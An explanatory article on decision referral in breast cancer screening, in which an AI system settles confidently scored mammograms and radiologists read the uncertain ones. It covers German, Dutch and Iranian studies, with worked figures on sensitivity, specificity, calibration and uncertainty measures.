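# Decision referral in mammography screening: AI settles the clear exams and radiologists read the uncertain ones

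## How screening mammograms are read and where decision referral fits

Mammography screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no signs of breast cancer, to find tumours while they are easier to treat. In many national programmes, two radiologists (physicians who specialise in reading medical images) judge every exam separately. About 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so almost all the exams are normal. The programmes are short of radiologists to read them.

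Decision referral is one proposal for sharing that work with software. An AI system scores every exam, closes those with very low scores as normal, flags those with very high scores as suspicious, and passes the rest to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed the design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) and simulated it on past exams from the German screening programme. Vara, the Berlin company that develops the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

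### From invitation to biopsy

The Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss (G-BA), the committee that decides what Germany's statutory health insurance covers, sets the rules of the German programme. Under its cancer screening directive, *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), every woman between 50 and 75 receives a personal invitation roughly every two years; the upper limit used to be 69. In October 2026 the committee lowered the starting age to 45, as the Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Krankenkassen* (2026). If the health ministry raises no legal objection, women of 45 to 49 can book an exam from August 2027 and should start to receive invitations in January 2028.

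About 14.5 million women are eligible now, and extending the age range would add 2.5 million. Hunger, Nekolla and Wanka-Pail report in *Extending the Age Range in Mammography Screening* that just over half of eligible women take part. If half of the 14.5 million attend every second year, they have about 3.6 million exams a year. Two physicians read each exam, which makes more than 7 million readings.

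A woman who accepts her screening invitation fills in a questionnaire about her medical history, and a radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). Usually no doctor is present. Over the next few days, two physicians read the images and compare them with any from her previous round. In this process, called double reading, the physicians must work independently, in different places or at different times, and neither knows what the other concluded. Each must normally read the exams of at least 5,000 women a year, which contain about 30 cancers.

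If both readers call the exam normal, the woman gets a letter, usually within seven working days, and hears nothing more until her next invitation. If at least one reader finds it suspicious, the exam goes to a consensus conference, where both readers and the physician in charge of the screening unit decide whether to invite her back for further tests (a recall). The follow-up appointment often starts with an ultrasound or additional X-ray views, which are enough to clear many women. Otherwise, a physician takes a tissue sample with a hollow needle (a biopsy), and a pathologist examines it.

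The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Of the exams, 11.8 percent went to a consensus conference. Of every 1,000 women, radiologists recalled 41.9, biopsied 10.4 and diagnosed cancer in 6.2. So the conference cleared almost two of every three exams that reached it, and roughly six in seven of the women it recalled did not have cancer.

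In more than half of the exams behind these figures, at least one reader used Vara's software, so they don't quite reflect unaided reading. Where neither reader did, the rates were 38.4 recalls and 6.0 cancers per 1,000. The leaflet that the G-BA encloses with the invitation gives the same 6 cancers but only about 30 recalls. The recall rate depends a good deal on how many of the women are attending for the first time. In PRAIM's weighted estimates, radiologists recalled about 95 of every 1,000 first-time attendees and about 26 of every 1,000 women who had come before.

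### What the accuracy measures count

Suppose 100,000 women go through the programme once, and radiologists recall 4,000 of them and find cancer in 600. According to the G-BA's leaflet, about 2 women in 1,000 are diagnosed with breast cancer during the two years before their next invitation, which makes another 200.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 600 | 200 | 800 |
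| No cancer | 3,400 | 95,800 | 99,200 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The 600 are screen-detected cancers, meaning the screening exam led to the diagnosis. The 200 are interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening exam and before the next one is due. Most interval cancers grew after the exam, according to the leaflet, though readers overlook some.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that readers call suspicious, here 600 of 800, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of cancer-free exams that they call normal, 95,800 of 99,200, or 96.6 percent. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one point of sensitivity equals 8 cancers in this population, while one point of specificity equals 992 healthy women.

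Measured sensitivity also depends on which cancers are counted. Leibig and colleagues excluded interval cancers. Their test data contained only cancers that the programme had detected and exams that a later screening round had confirmed as normal, so the two readers together had a sensitivity of 100 percent by construction. A single radiologist's sensitivity is therefore the share of the pair's detected cancers that the radiologist found. At two screening sites whose exams were not used to develop the AI, the average radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 93.4 percent.

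In the population of 100,000, one reader alone catches about 523 of the 600 screen-detected cancers, and a second reading of all 100,000 exams adds the other 77. The first reader also calls about 6,500 cancer-free exams suspicious. That is nearly twice the number of healthy women the programme recalls, because the conference has not yet dismissed any of these exams. This way of counting leaves out cancers that both readers missed and the AI flagged, which limits what the 2022 simulation can show for or against AI.

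Sensitivity and specificity describe yes-or-no verdicts, but an AI system produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an exam counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes it as the probability that a random cancer exam scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every cancer exam scores higher than every normal one.

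The AI in the German simulation had an AUROC of 0.951 at the two outside sites. Among the 600 cancers and 99,200 normal exams, a randomly chosen cancer had a higher score than a randomly chosen normal exam about 95% of the time. Even so, an average of some 4,900 normal exams scored above each cancer. The cancers' scores vary widely, and a minority of hard cancers with low scores can account for much of that average while many others score close to the top. Decision referral depends on this spread because it uses the AI's classification only at the two ends of the scale.

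### The three branches

Decision referral uses two thresholds, whereas standalone AI uses one and decides every exam. Exams scoring below the lower threshold go to normal triage, which marks them as normal. Exams scoring above the upper threshold go to the safety net, which flags them as suspicious. Exams with scores in between form the referred band, and radiologists read them without seeing the AI's result. In PRAIM, the software put 56.7 percent of exams below the lower threshold and 1.5 percent above the upper one, which leaves about 41,800 of every 100,000 women in the referred band. If the two thresholds are set to the same value, the band disappears and the system becomes standalone AI.

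The effect of a "normal" or "suspicious" label depends on where in the pathway the system is used. Leibig and colleagues placed it with one reader, before the consensus conference. A safety-net flag then counts as one positive vote and sends the exam to the conference, where physicians review it before anyone contacts the woman. Normal triage counts as one negative vote, and a second reader working without the software still looks at the images. If both readers use the software, both negative votes rest on the same low score.

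Verboom and colleagues simulated decision referral on Dutch screening data in 2025. In their simulation, a "suspicious" exam, one above the upper threshold, led straight to recall with no radiologist involved. In the German arrangement, a false flag takes up some of the conference's time, but the conference clears so many exams that the woman will often never hear of it. In the Dutch one, she is called back for tests she did not need. The same upper threshold is therefore much riskier without a conference to review the flagged exams.

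In practice, the German software left more to the radiologist than the three branches suggest. Eisemann and colleagues describe normal triage as a tag in the worklist that the radiologist was free to disregard. The safety net alerted the radiologist only after they had read a high-scoring exam and called it unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspect region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The G-BA's directive requires two physicians to read every exam, so none could be closed unread. The 2022 simulation, by contrast, treated every confident AI verdict as final. The researchers therefore didn't have to guess how radiologists would respond to a prompt, but their results describe a more automated system than the one German sites later used.

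### Other ways to add AI, and the trouble with one-sided triage

The most obvious alternative is to let AI replace the second reader. The AI assesses every exam, including those with middling scores, and one radiologist still reads them all. ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, tested this arrangement. It found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did and cut the reading workload by 44 percent, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. MASAI, a randomised trial also run in Sweden, used AI to send low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. The workload fell by 44 percent there as well, entirely because low-risk exams had no second reading, and every exam still had at least one human reader. Decision referral, at least in its fully automated form,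 goes further than either approach because it leaves some exams with no human reader.

Another approach combines the radiologist's judgement and the AI's score into one prediction for each exam. This can improve accuracy, but as Leibig and colleagues point out, a radiologist still has to read every exam, so it saves no labour.

Normal triage, in which the AI closes only the exams it scores as normal, is the method most similar to decision referral. Researchers tried it on mammograms several times before 2022 and found that taking a sizeable share of exams off the radiologists' hands could mean an unacceptable loss of sensitivity. Suppose 3 percent of screen-detected cancers score below the lower threshold. In the population of 100,000 women, normal triage would then close the exams for 18 of the 600 cancers. A single radiologist with the usual sensitivity would have caught about 16 of those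 18, or perhaps fewer if cancers that look harmless to the AI also tend to look harmless to people. Nothing else in the design makes up for this loss, because the radiologist reads the remaining exams exactly as before. Sensitivity can therefore at best stay the same, unless radiologists read more accurately when they have fewer exams, which is possible but not something a screening programme should rely on. Lowering the threshold loses fewer cancers but also closes fewer exams.

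One commercial product that closed normal exams had already tried to compensate by picking out, among women whom both readers had cleared, those most likely to have a missed cancer, so they could be offered MRI or ultrasound. This approach targets cancers that would otherwise surface later, and it requires additional imaging. It does not help when a cancer is visible on the current mammogram and one of the two readers misses it.

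The safety net is meant to catch the 77 cancers in 100,000 women that a single reader misses and the other finds. If it flags more than 16 of them, the reader and the software together find more cancers than the reader alone, even after the losses to normal triage. The safety net also causes extra false alarms among the high-scoring exams. Normal triage offsets some of these, because the software closes some of the 6,500 cancer-free exams that a reader would have called suspicious. The overall result depends on how the scores fall on real exams. In the simulation, sensitivity at the two outside sites was 2.6 percentage points higher than the single radiologist's, and specificity was 1.0 point higher.

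## From an image score to a judgement of confidence

### From four views to one number

Decision referral applies its two thresholds to a single number per exam, which a convolutional neural network computes from the images. The network consists of layers of small filters, each a grid of perhaps three by three weights that moves across the image. At each position the software multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds the results, so the total is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and bright specks. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, which the software shrinks between layers, so deeper filters respond to larger and more complex shapes, such as a dense mass with a ragged outline. The last layer multiplies each remaining feature by a weight and adds the results into one value, z. The logistic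 function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 3 gives 0.95.

In training, the software compares its score for each example with the known outcome and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. For the German system, Leibig and colleagues took the outcomes from biopsy reports. Radiologists also outlined the biopsied findings, so the network had labels for small patches and single images as well as for complete exams. A label for the whole exam gives little guidance by itself, because the only sign of cancer may be a cluster of calcifications (specks of calcium, each a few pixels wide) somewhere in four images of several million pixels each.

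Systems differ in how they merge the four views. Lunit's Insight MMG scores each image from 0 to 100 and uses the highest of the four scores for the exam, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Other networks merge the features of the views before the last layer, which lets them learn, for example, that a shadow in only one view is often overlapping tissue. A network can take in images from the previous screening round in the same way, so that a new spot raises the score more than one that has looked the same for years. Leibig and colleagues used single exams of four views each, while the radiologists in the programme could also consult earlier images.

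*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary on the site HealthManagement, describes the model used in the Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues. One network marks suspicious regions, a second scores each region, and a final step combines the region scores into an exam score from 1 to 100, which the researchers call the probability of malignancy.

### What a score of 0.9 means

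A score between 0 and 1 is a probability of cancer only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of exams scoring 0.9 show cancer, about 20 percent of those scoring 0.2 do, and so on. There are good reasons to expect that a mammography network isn't calibrated for screening.

Cancer is much rarer in screening than in the training data. With 6 cancers per 1,000 exams, a network could be right 99.4 percent of the time by calling everything normal, so developers collect extra cancers or make each one count for more during training. Leibig and colleagues oversampled suspicious exams. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026) trained their model with a balanced penalty to offset the shortage of cancers among the examples.

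Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of cancers and normal exams and is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.9 means images with that score are nine times as common among cancers as among normal exams. In screening, normal exams outnumber cancers by about 166 to 1, so only about 5 percent of women with that score have cancer. At 0.99, the share is about 37 percent. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 0.6 percent, the average risk among all women screened.

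An exam with the highest AI score can still be far from certain to show cancer. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports on 122,969 past Norwegian exams that an AI system scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists had read only the exams with a score of 10, about a tenth of the total, they would have found 5.3 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 6.1 with ordinary double reading. Most of the cancers were in this group, but only about 1 in 19 of its exams led to a detected cancer.

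Overconfidence distorts the scale further. The usual training penalty for a cancer exam is −ln(p), where p is the score. The penalty falls from 0.105 at a score of 0.9 to 0.010 at 0.99 but never quite reaches zero. Training can therefore reduce the penalty on examples the network already classifies correctly by pushing their scores closer to 0 or 1. The network then gives new images extreme scores more often than its accuracy justifies. In the Radiological Society of North America press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch study, named overconfidence as the reason the score is "not always a good predictor of certainty."

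Decision referral can still work with a badly calibrated score, because a threshold depends only on the order of the exams. For example, squaring every score and both thresholds would leave each exam in the same group. Developers choose the thresholds by counting how many cancers and normal exams fall on each side in past data. Problems arise when a new mammography machine shifts the scores but the thresholds stay the same, or when someone reads a score's distance from 0.5 as a measure of doubt, which is close to what the Dutch method does.

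### Confidence as position, and confidence as a second output

In the German system, confidence depends only on where the score lies relative to the two thresholds. This makes the rule easy to check, but the rule does not separate an ordinary normal mammogram from an unusual image that happens to score low, for instance because the training data contained nothing like it.

Researchers have tried to get that information from the network itself. A common technique is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but the Monte Carlo version keeps it on and scores the same image many times with different units switched off. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer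 Detection AI* (2025) defines the uncertainty of a cancer prediction as the standard deviation of these repeated scores.

The spread of scores across runs can carry information that the average lacks. If three runs on one exam give 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and three runs on another give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, both exams average 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.02 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Such a difference could matter more between two exams that both average 0.1, since a system that relied on the average would settle both without a radiologist.

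The Dutch group first tried such measures on individual regions. In *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024) used 6,477 suspicious regions that a commercial detection program had marked in 367 exams with cancer and 367 without. They ran the network repeatedly, skipping whole layers at random, and compared the variance of the outputs with the entropy of their average, which is highest when the average is 0.5. Over all regions the network had a sensitivity of 92.1 percent, against 90.9 percent for two radiologists at the same specificity. On the half of the regions that each measure ranked as most certain, the network's sensitivity was 96.9 and 97.1 percent. The two measures thus performed almost equally well, but radiologists may also have found those regions easier, so the result doesn't show that the network should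 take them over.

### The Dutch study of 2025

Verboom and colleagues moved from regions to whole exams in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (*Radiology*, August 2025). They ran their model on 41,469 exams of 15,522 women (median age 59) from a screening unit in Utrecht, taken between 2003 and 2018. The data included 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. The 2024 test had nearly the same numbers, so the two studies probably share most of their cancers.

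Two radiologists had read each exam, with arbitration when they disagreed. The researchers split the women into two halves with equal rates of recall and cancer, chose the cut-offs on one half and tested them on the other.

Their rule uses two numbers per exam, a score and an uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above its cut-off, two radiologists read the exam, whatever its score. Otherwise, recall depends only on the score. The researchers looked for the pair of cut-offs that left the fewest exams to radiologists while detecting at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women.

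The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures, some based on Monte Carlo dropout and others on the probability itself. They computed each for either the most suspicious region or all regions. Three of the eight allowed the AI to take over part of the exams without a loss. The best was the entropy of the mean score of the most suspicious region. Verboom had expected the measures that included every region to do better, she said in *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), an interview with the American Journal of Managed Care.

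With that measure, radiologists would have read 61.9 percent of the exams. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for double reading. The detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7, a difference of about two cancers in the roughly 20,700 test exams. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000 for the detection rate, so a test of this size could not have shown a small drop in detection.

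The model, with an AUROC of 0.92, was weaker than a single radiologist. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that at the same specificity, the model found 62.1 percent of the cancers and the radiologist 69.2 percent. Two radiologists together found 72.3 percent. That is well below the 91 percent calculated from the cancer counts (332 of 366), perhaps because the researchers also counted as misses some cancers that screening found only at a later round. If the AI had decided every exam and had to find as many cancers as double reading, it would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice the actual rate.

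The uncertainty measure separated the exams on which this mediocre model did well from those on which it did badly, with an AUROC of 0.96 on the certain exams and 0.87 on the uncertain ones. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because exams with middling scores are hard to rank and mostly end up in the uncertain group, so a comparison with radiologists on the same exams is more informative. On the certain exams, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.4 percent at the same specificity as double reading, against 88.9 percent for the two radiologists. The certain group in the test half contained only about 77 cancers, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to fewer than three cancers.

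Cancer was about as common in the uncertain group (8.6 per 1,000) as in the certain one (9.8), but it was harder to find. The published rates imply that the two radiologists caught about 60 percent of the cancers among the uncertain exams. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the AI was less certain. Radiologists therefore keep the difficult exams, and the average exam they read is harder than before.

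Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both appear white on a mammogram. The researchers found no clear differences in the size or type of cancers between the certain and uncertain groups.

In the test half, the strategy missed one screen-detected cancer on an exam that the measure had classed as certain. One radiologist had rated the 52-year-old woman's right breast 1 on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale, which means nothing to report, and the other had rated it 4, suspicious. She was recalled after arbitration, and the calcifications turned out to be ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave the exam a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, so under the rule she would have received a normal result without a radiologist reading the exam. Two other women had invasive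 cancers that the AI also scored too low for a recall, at 40 and 44, but their uncertainties were 0.86 and 0.98, so the rule sent both exams to radiologists.

The uncertainty measure covers only the step that scores the regions. If the detector misses a tumour, the classifier has no region to score there, and the exam can be labelled normal with high certainty. The researchers left detection out of the measure because the detector runs at high sensitivity and should miss little. All the images came from one unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the measure's behaviour on unfamiliar images is unknown.

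### An entropy cut-off is a pair of thresholds

For a score p between 0 and 1, the binary entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy of a score p is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both give 0.47, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged.

The entropy H rises as the score goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls as it goes from 0.5 to 1. For any cut-off h between 0 and 1, there is therefore exactly one score q below 0.5 with H(q) = h, and the entropy exceeds h exactly when the score lies between q and 1 − q. With a cut-off of 0.72, for example, q is about 0.2, so referring every exam with an entropy above 0.72 means referring every exam that scores between about 0.2 and 0.8.

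If the uncertainty and the recall decision came from the same score, the Dutch rule would be a special case of the German one, with a lower threshold of q and an upper threshold of 1 − q. The separate cut-off for recall would have no effect as long as it lay between those thresholds. Unlike the German system, the Dutch one could not move one threshold without moving the other.

In practice the two numbers come from different steps of the model. The entropy uses the score of one region, and the recall decision uses the merged score of the exam. The three published examples show that the scales differ:

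| Exam score | Reported uncertainty | Entropy if computed from the exam score | Region score that fits the reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 44 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

The last column assumes that the region scored below 0.5, since each entropy value also fits a score above 0.5. The rule classed the first exam as certain and the second as uncertain, so the entropy cut-off is between 0.57 and 0.86. This corresponds to a lower threshold between 0.13 and 0.28 on the region score and an upper one between 0.72 and 0.87. Two exams with the same exam score can have different top regions, so the rule isn't exactly equivalent to two thresholds on the exam score. It is still close to the German design and sorts exams into the same three groups.

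The Dutch band is symmetric around 0.5, but a system's mistakes at the two ends are not equally serious. On a calibrated scale, even a lower threshold of 0.13 would let the system call an exam normal despite a 12 percent chance of cancer. German radiologists find cancer in about 15 percent of the women they recall, so such an exam would be nearly as suspicious as a typical recall. The region scores can't be calibrated probabilities for a screening population, or the rule would have missed far more than one cancer. A developer who recalibrated the classifier and kept the entropy cut-off would make the system dangerous without changing how well it ranks the exams.

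Verboom and colleagues also tested a strategy without any uncertainty measure. It did much worse, requiring radiologists to read 91.1 percent of the exams to keep detection and recall at the level of double reading. But this strategy was normal triage without a safety net, in which the AI closed the low-scoring exams and sent the high-scoring ones to radiologists. The entropy rule lets the AI act on both low- and high-scoring exams, and AI decisions account for 19 percent of the recalls. Part of its advantage may come from those recalls, but the results can't show how much. The study lacks a comparison with a strategy that uses a lower and an upper threshold on the exam score, set on the same data.

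The measures that needed more computation were no better than the simpler ones at identifying the exams on which the model was reliable. In this dataset, there is little sign that a separate uncertainty estimate adds much to the score. Verboom told RSNA that the study's key message was the usefulness of building uncertainty estimates into AI models, and that this particular split of the work might not be the best one. According to AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography, Practical Applications*, the researchers suggested a more cautious split, in which the AI alone would handle only exams with a low score and high certainty and radiologists would read the rest.

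### When the radiologist is the one in doubt

Ahmadinejad and colleagues, working mainly at hospitals and universities in Tehran, reversed the direction of referral in an October 2026 study. The radiologist read every case, and the AI decided the ones the radiologist was uncertain about, regardless of its own confidence.

The study included 600 screening cases, 120 of them with cancer. Four junior radiologists with two to five years of experience in mammography each read 300 cases. Readers who were undecided could enter BI-RADS 0 (incomplete assessment) or BI-RADS 3 (probably benign), and the researchers treated both as uncertain. The readers recorded a verdict, then saw the AI's marks and risk score and could revise their verdict. In one scenario, the AI's classification replaced the reader's verdict in every uncertain case.

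| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's result | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI decides the radiologist's uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| More suspicious verdict of the two counts | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The abstract pairs the sensitivity of 83.9 percent with the specificity of 91.1 percent, but these belong to different scenarios.

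The unaided sensitivity of 54.8 percent is very low, partly because of how the researchers counted uncertain readings. In a second calculation that treats these readings differently, the radiologists alone have a sensitivity of 67.3 percent and a specificity of 87.3 percent. Both figures are higher than in the first calculation, which suggests that the first one scored an uncertain answer as wrong whether or not the woman had cancer. If so, any method that forces a decision would look better, even one that decided at random. Compared with the second calculation, letting the AI decide raised specificity by a statistically significant 3.8 points and sensitivity by 3.2 points, which was not significant (p = 0.1).

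The readers were also inexperienced, and a fifth of their cases were cancers. The average radiologist's 87.2 percent in the German simulation was measured against an easier standard, but the gap is still large. An AI system that helps junior readers with their doubtful cases may be much less useful to radiologists who each read 5,000 women's exams a year. The AI also marked about a quarter of the cancer-free cases as suspicious, which is poor by the standards of a screening programme.

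This arrangement saves no reading time, and it depends on how often a reader reports being uncertain. Reported uncertainty ranged from 8.5 percent for one reader to 22.6 percent for another, the least experienced of the four. With a fixed band on an AI score, the same exams go to a radiologist regardless of who is on duty.

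## The German simulation of decision referral

### The exams

Leibig and colleagues gathered 1,193,197 screening exams, taken from January 2007 to December 2020, from 453,104 women aged 50 to 70 at eight German sites. Press reports, including AuntMinnieEurope's *Why radiologists and AI must work together on breast cancer screening*, gave the study's size as nearly 1.2 million exams, but the accuracy results come from 104,518 of them. The researchers trained the network on more than 367,000 exams, according to Kiros (2022) in *Why Doctors Using AI More Accurate Than AI or Doctors Alone*.

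Six of the sites supplied the exams for building the system. The researchers split these exams by woman, with 70 percent of the women in the training set, 15 percent in the validation set, which they used to choose the thresholds, and 15 percent in an internal test set. Splitting by exam could have put a woman's 2012 mammogram in the training set and her 2014 mammogram in the test set. Breasts look much the same from one round to the next, so the network might then have done well partly by recognising her.

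The other two sites supplied an external test set. A network can perform well on images from its training sites for the wrong reasons, a problem called shortcut learning. For example, if one machine took an unusually large share of the cancer images, the network could learn to treat the look of that machine's images as a sign of cancer. This shortcut would not help at a site that wasn't used for training.

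| Test set | Sites | Screen-detected cancers | Normal exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 6 | 1,670 | 19,997 |
| External | 2 | 2,793 | 80,058 |

An exam counted as normal if the woman came back at least 24 months later and the programme again found no cancer.

The external set has about 34 cancers per 1,000 exams, more than five times the rate in screening, because the researchers deliberately collected extra cancers. They also collected extra exams that had gone to the consensus conference. The extra cancers do not distort sensitivity, which is calculated only from cancers, but the extra conference exams would distort specificity because they include the normal exams on which readers raise the most false alarms.

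Leibig and colleagues weighted their validation and test exams to match the mix of exam types in the German programme. This mix affects measured specificity. For example, if 10 of every 100 normal exams in the programme were difficult, and a reader called half of the difficult ones suspicious but only 2 percent of the easy ones, the reader's specificity would be 93.2 percent. In a sample where 40 of every 100 normal exams were difficult, the same reader's specificity would be 78.8 percent. Counting each difficult exam as 0.25 exams and each easy one as 1.5 would restore the programme's mix and the 93.2 percent specificity.

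### The rule for each exam

The simulation used the AI's verdict on every exam outside the referred band. Inside the band, it used the verdict a radiologist had entered years earlier, without AI and before the consensus conference. Those verdicts were decisions about real patients, whereas radiologists in laboratory studies often read a batch they know contains many cancers, and their readings don't affect anyone's care.

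For the main results, the researchers set the lower threshold so that 97 percent of cancers in the validation data scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98 percent of normal exams scored below it. They call this setting NT@0.97+SN@0.98, for normal triage and safety net. It gave the best trade-off on the validation data of the 16 combinations they report.

Two radiologists read each exam, and the researchers averaged their decisions, so a cancer that only one of them flagged counted as half found. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) write in their systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that the simulation used only the first reader's decision, but Leibig and colleagues describe using both.

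The two readers' average sensitivity shows how often they disagreed about a cancer. If both readers found a share b of the cancers and only one found the rest, the average sensitivity is b + (1 − b)/2. At the external sites it was 87.2 percent, so b was 74.4 percent. About a quarter of the cancers there, some 715 of 2,793, were therefore found by only one reader.

Vara's *Decision Referral*, a web page for general readers, swaps the share of cancers found by both readers with the share found by only one. It gives an average sensitivity of 84.4 percent at ten German units and puts the share found by only one reader at 69 percent. By the same formula, both readers find about 69 percent and only one finds the other 31 percent.

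### Results

| | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **External sites** | | |
| Average radiologist | 87.2% (85.6–88.7) | 93.4% (93.2–93.6) |
| Standalone AI | 84.6% (83.3–85.9) | 91.3% (91.1–91.5) |
| Decision referral | 89.8% (88.5–91.1) | 94.3% (94.2–94.5) |
| **Internal sites** | | |
| Average radiologist | 85.7% (83.6–87.9) | 93.4% (93.1–93.7) |
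| Standalone AI | 84.2% (82.4–85.8) | 89.5% (89.0–89.9) |
| Decision referral | 89.7% (87.9–91.3) | 93.8% (93.6–94.1) |

The researchers set the standalone AI's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 86 percent on the validation data. At the external sites, the AI had lower sensitivity and lower specificity than the average radiologist. Lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity would have reduced specificity further, and raising it would have done the reverse.

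At the external sites, decision referral had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points higher than the average radiologist's and a specificity 1.0 point higher. At the internal sites, the differences were 4.0 and 0.5 points (the researchers calculated all differences before rounding). For the population of 100,000 women with 600 screen-detected cancers, the external result means that one reader using decision referral finds about 16 more cancers and raises roughly 1,000 fewer false alarms. This was possible because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the exams it decided, with an AUROC of 0.982 in both test sets.

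Sensitivity with decision referral was almost the same in both test sets. The gain was larger at the internal sites mainly because the radiologists there had found a smaller share of the cancers. How much a programme's readers would benefit therefore depends a good deal on how well they already detect cancer.

The researchers calculated the confidence intervals by drawing 1,000 random samples from the test exams, with replacement, and each time picking one of the two readers' verdicts for every exam. The sensitivity intervals for the radiologist and for decision referral overlap slightly at the external sites, but the difference in sensitivity is significant (p < 0.0001). Both methods judged the same exams and often gave the same verdict, so the difference is more certain than either sensitivity alone. The researchers tested it by randomly swapping the two methods' verdicts on individual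 exams 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap that large.

These calculations account for chance differences between exams and between readers, but not between sites. With only two external sites, it is hard to tell how much the gain would vary across Germany.

Triaging performance was 63.0 percent at the external sites and 60.7 percent at the internal ones. For standalone AI, the published triaging performance equals the specificity in both test sets, so the measure must be a share of the cancer-free exams. As a share of all exams, the external figure would be almost the same, at about 62.6 percent. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medicine, told Kiros that "nearly three-quarters" of exams would need no radiologist. His figure fits the settings with a looser lower threshold, which tagged 73.8 percent as normal, rather than the main setting.

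### Which cancers it helped to find

The researchers also compared sensitivity by type of cancer, breast density, size of the lesion, screening site and manufacturer of the mammography machine. The gains by type of cancer and by its appearance on the image, in percentage points, were all statistically significant:

| | External sites | Internal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancers | +2.5 | +4.1 |
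| In situ cancers | +4.9 | +3.8 |
| Masses | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Calcifications | +4.4 | +5.1 |

At the external sites, sensitivity rose most for in situ cancers and calcifications, two groups that overlap because in situ cancer often shows up as calcifications. The gain for invasive cancers was smaller but more valuable, since some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman.

Sensitivity rose for lesions of every size. Across breast density categories, the gains ranged from 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points at the external sites and from 1.0 to 8.3 points at the internal ones. The researchers report significant gains for the two middle density categories, which include about 80 percent of screened women. They do not report a significant gain for extremely dense breasts, in which tumours are hardest to see.

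Standalone AI found significantly fewer cancers than the radiologists in several subgroups. With decision referral, the number of cancers found did not drop significantly in any subgroup, at any of the eight sites, or on machines from any of the three manufacturers (Siemens, Hologic and Fuji). This is reassuring, but a small subgroup can hide a real loss. In a subgroup of 100 cancers, each cancer accounts for a full percentage point of sensitivity, so a real loss of a few points could easily be mistaken for chance. The researchers used exams from other manufacturers' machines, 12.3 percent of the total, only for training, so there are no results for those machines.

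### A comparison with one reader

In the German programme, no radiologist decides an exam alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, write that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems of countries such as Australia, Sweden and the UK. Leibig and colleagues answer that the individual reader is the right comparison because they designed their system for that reader, before the consensus conference.

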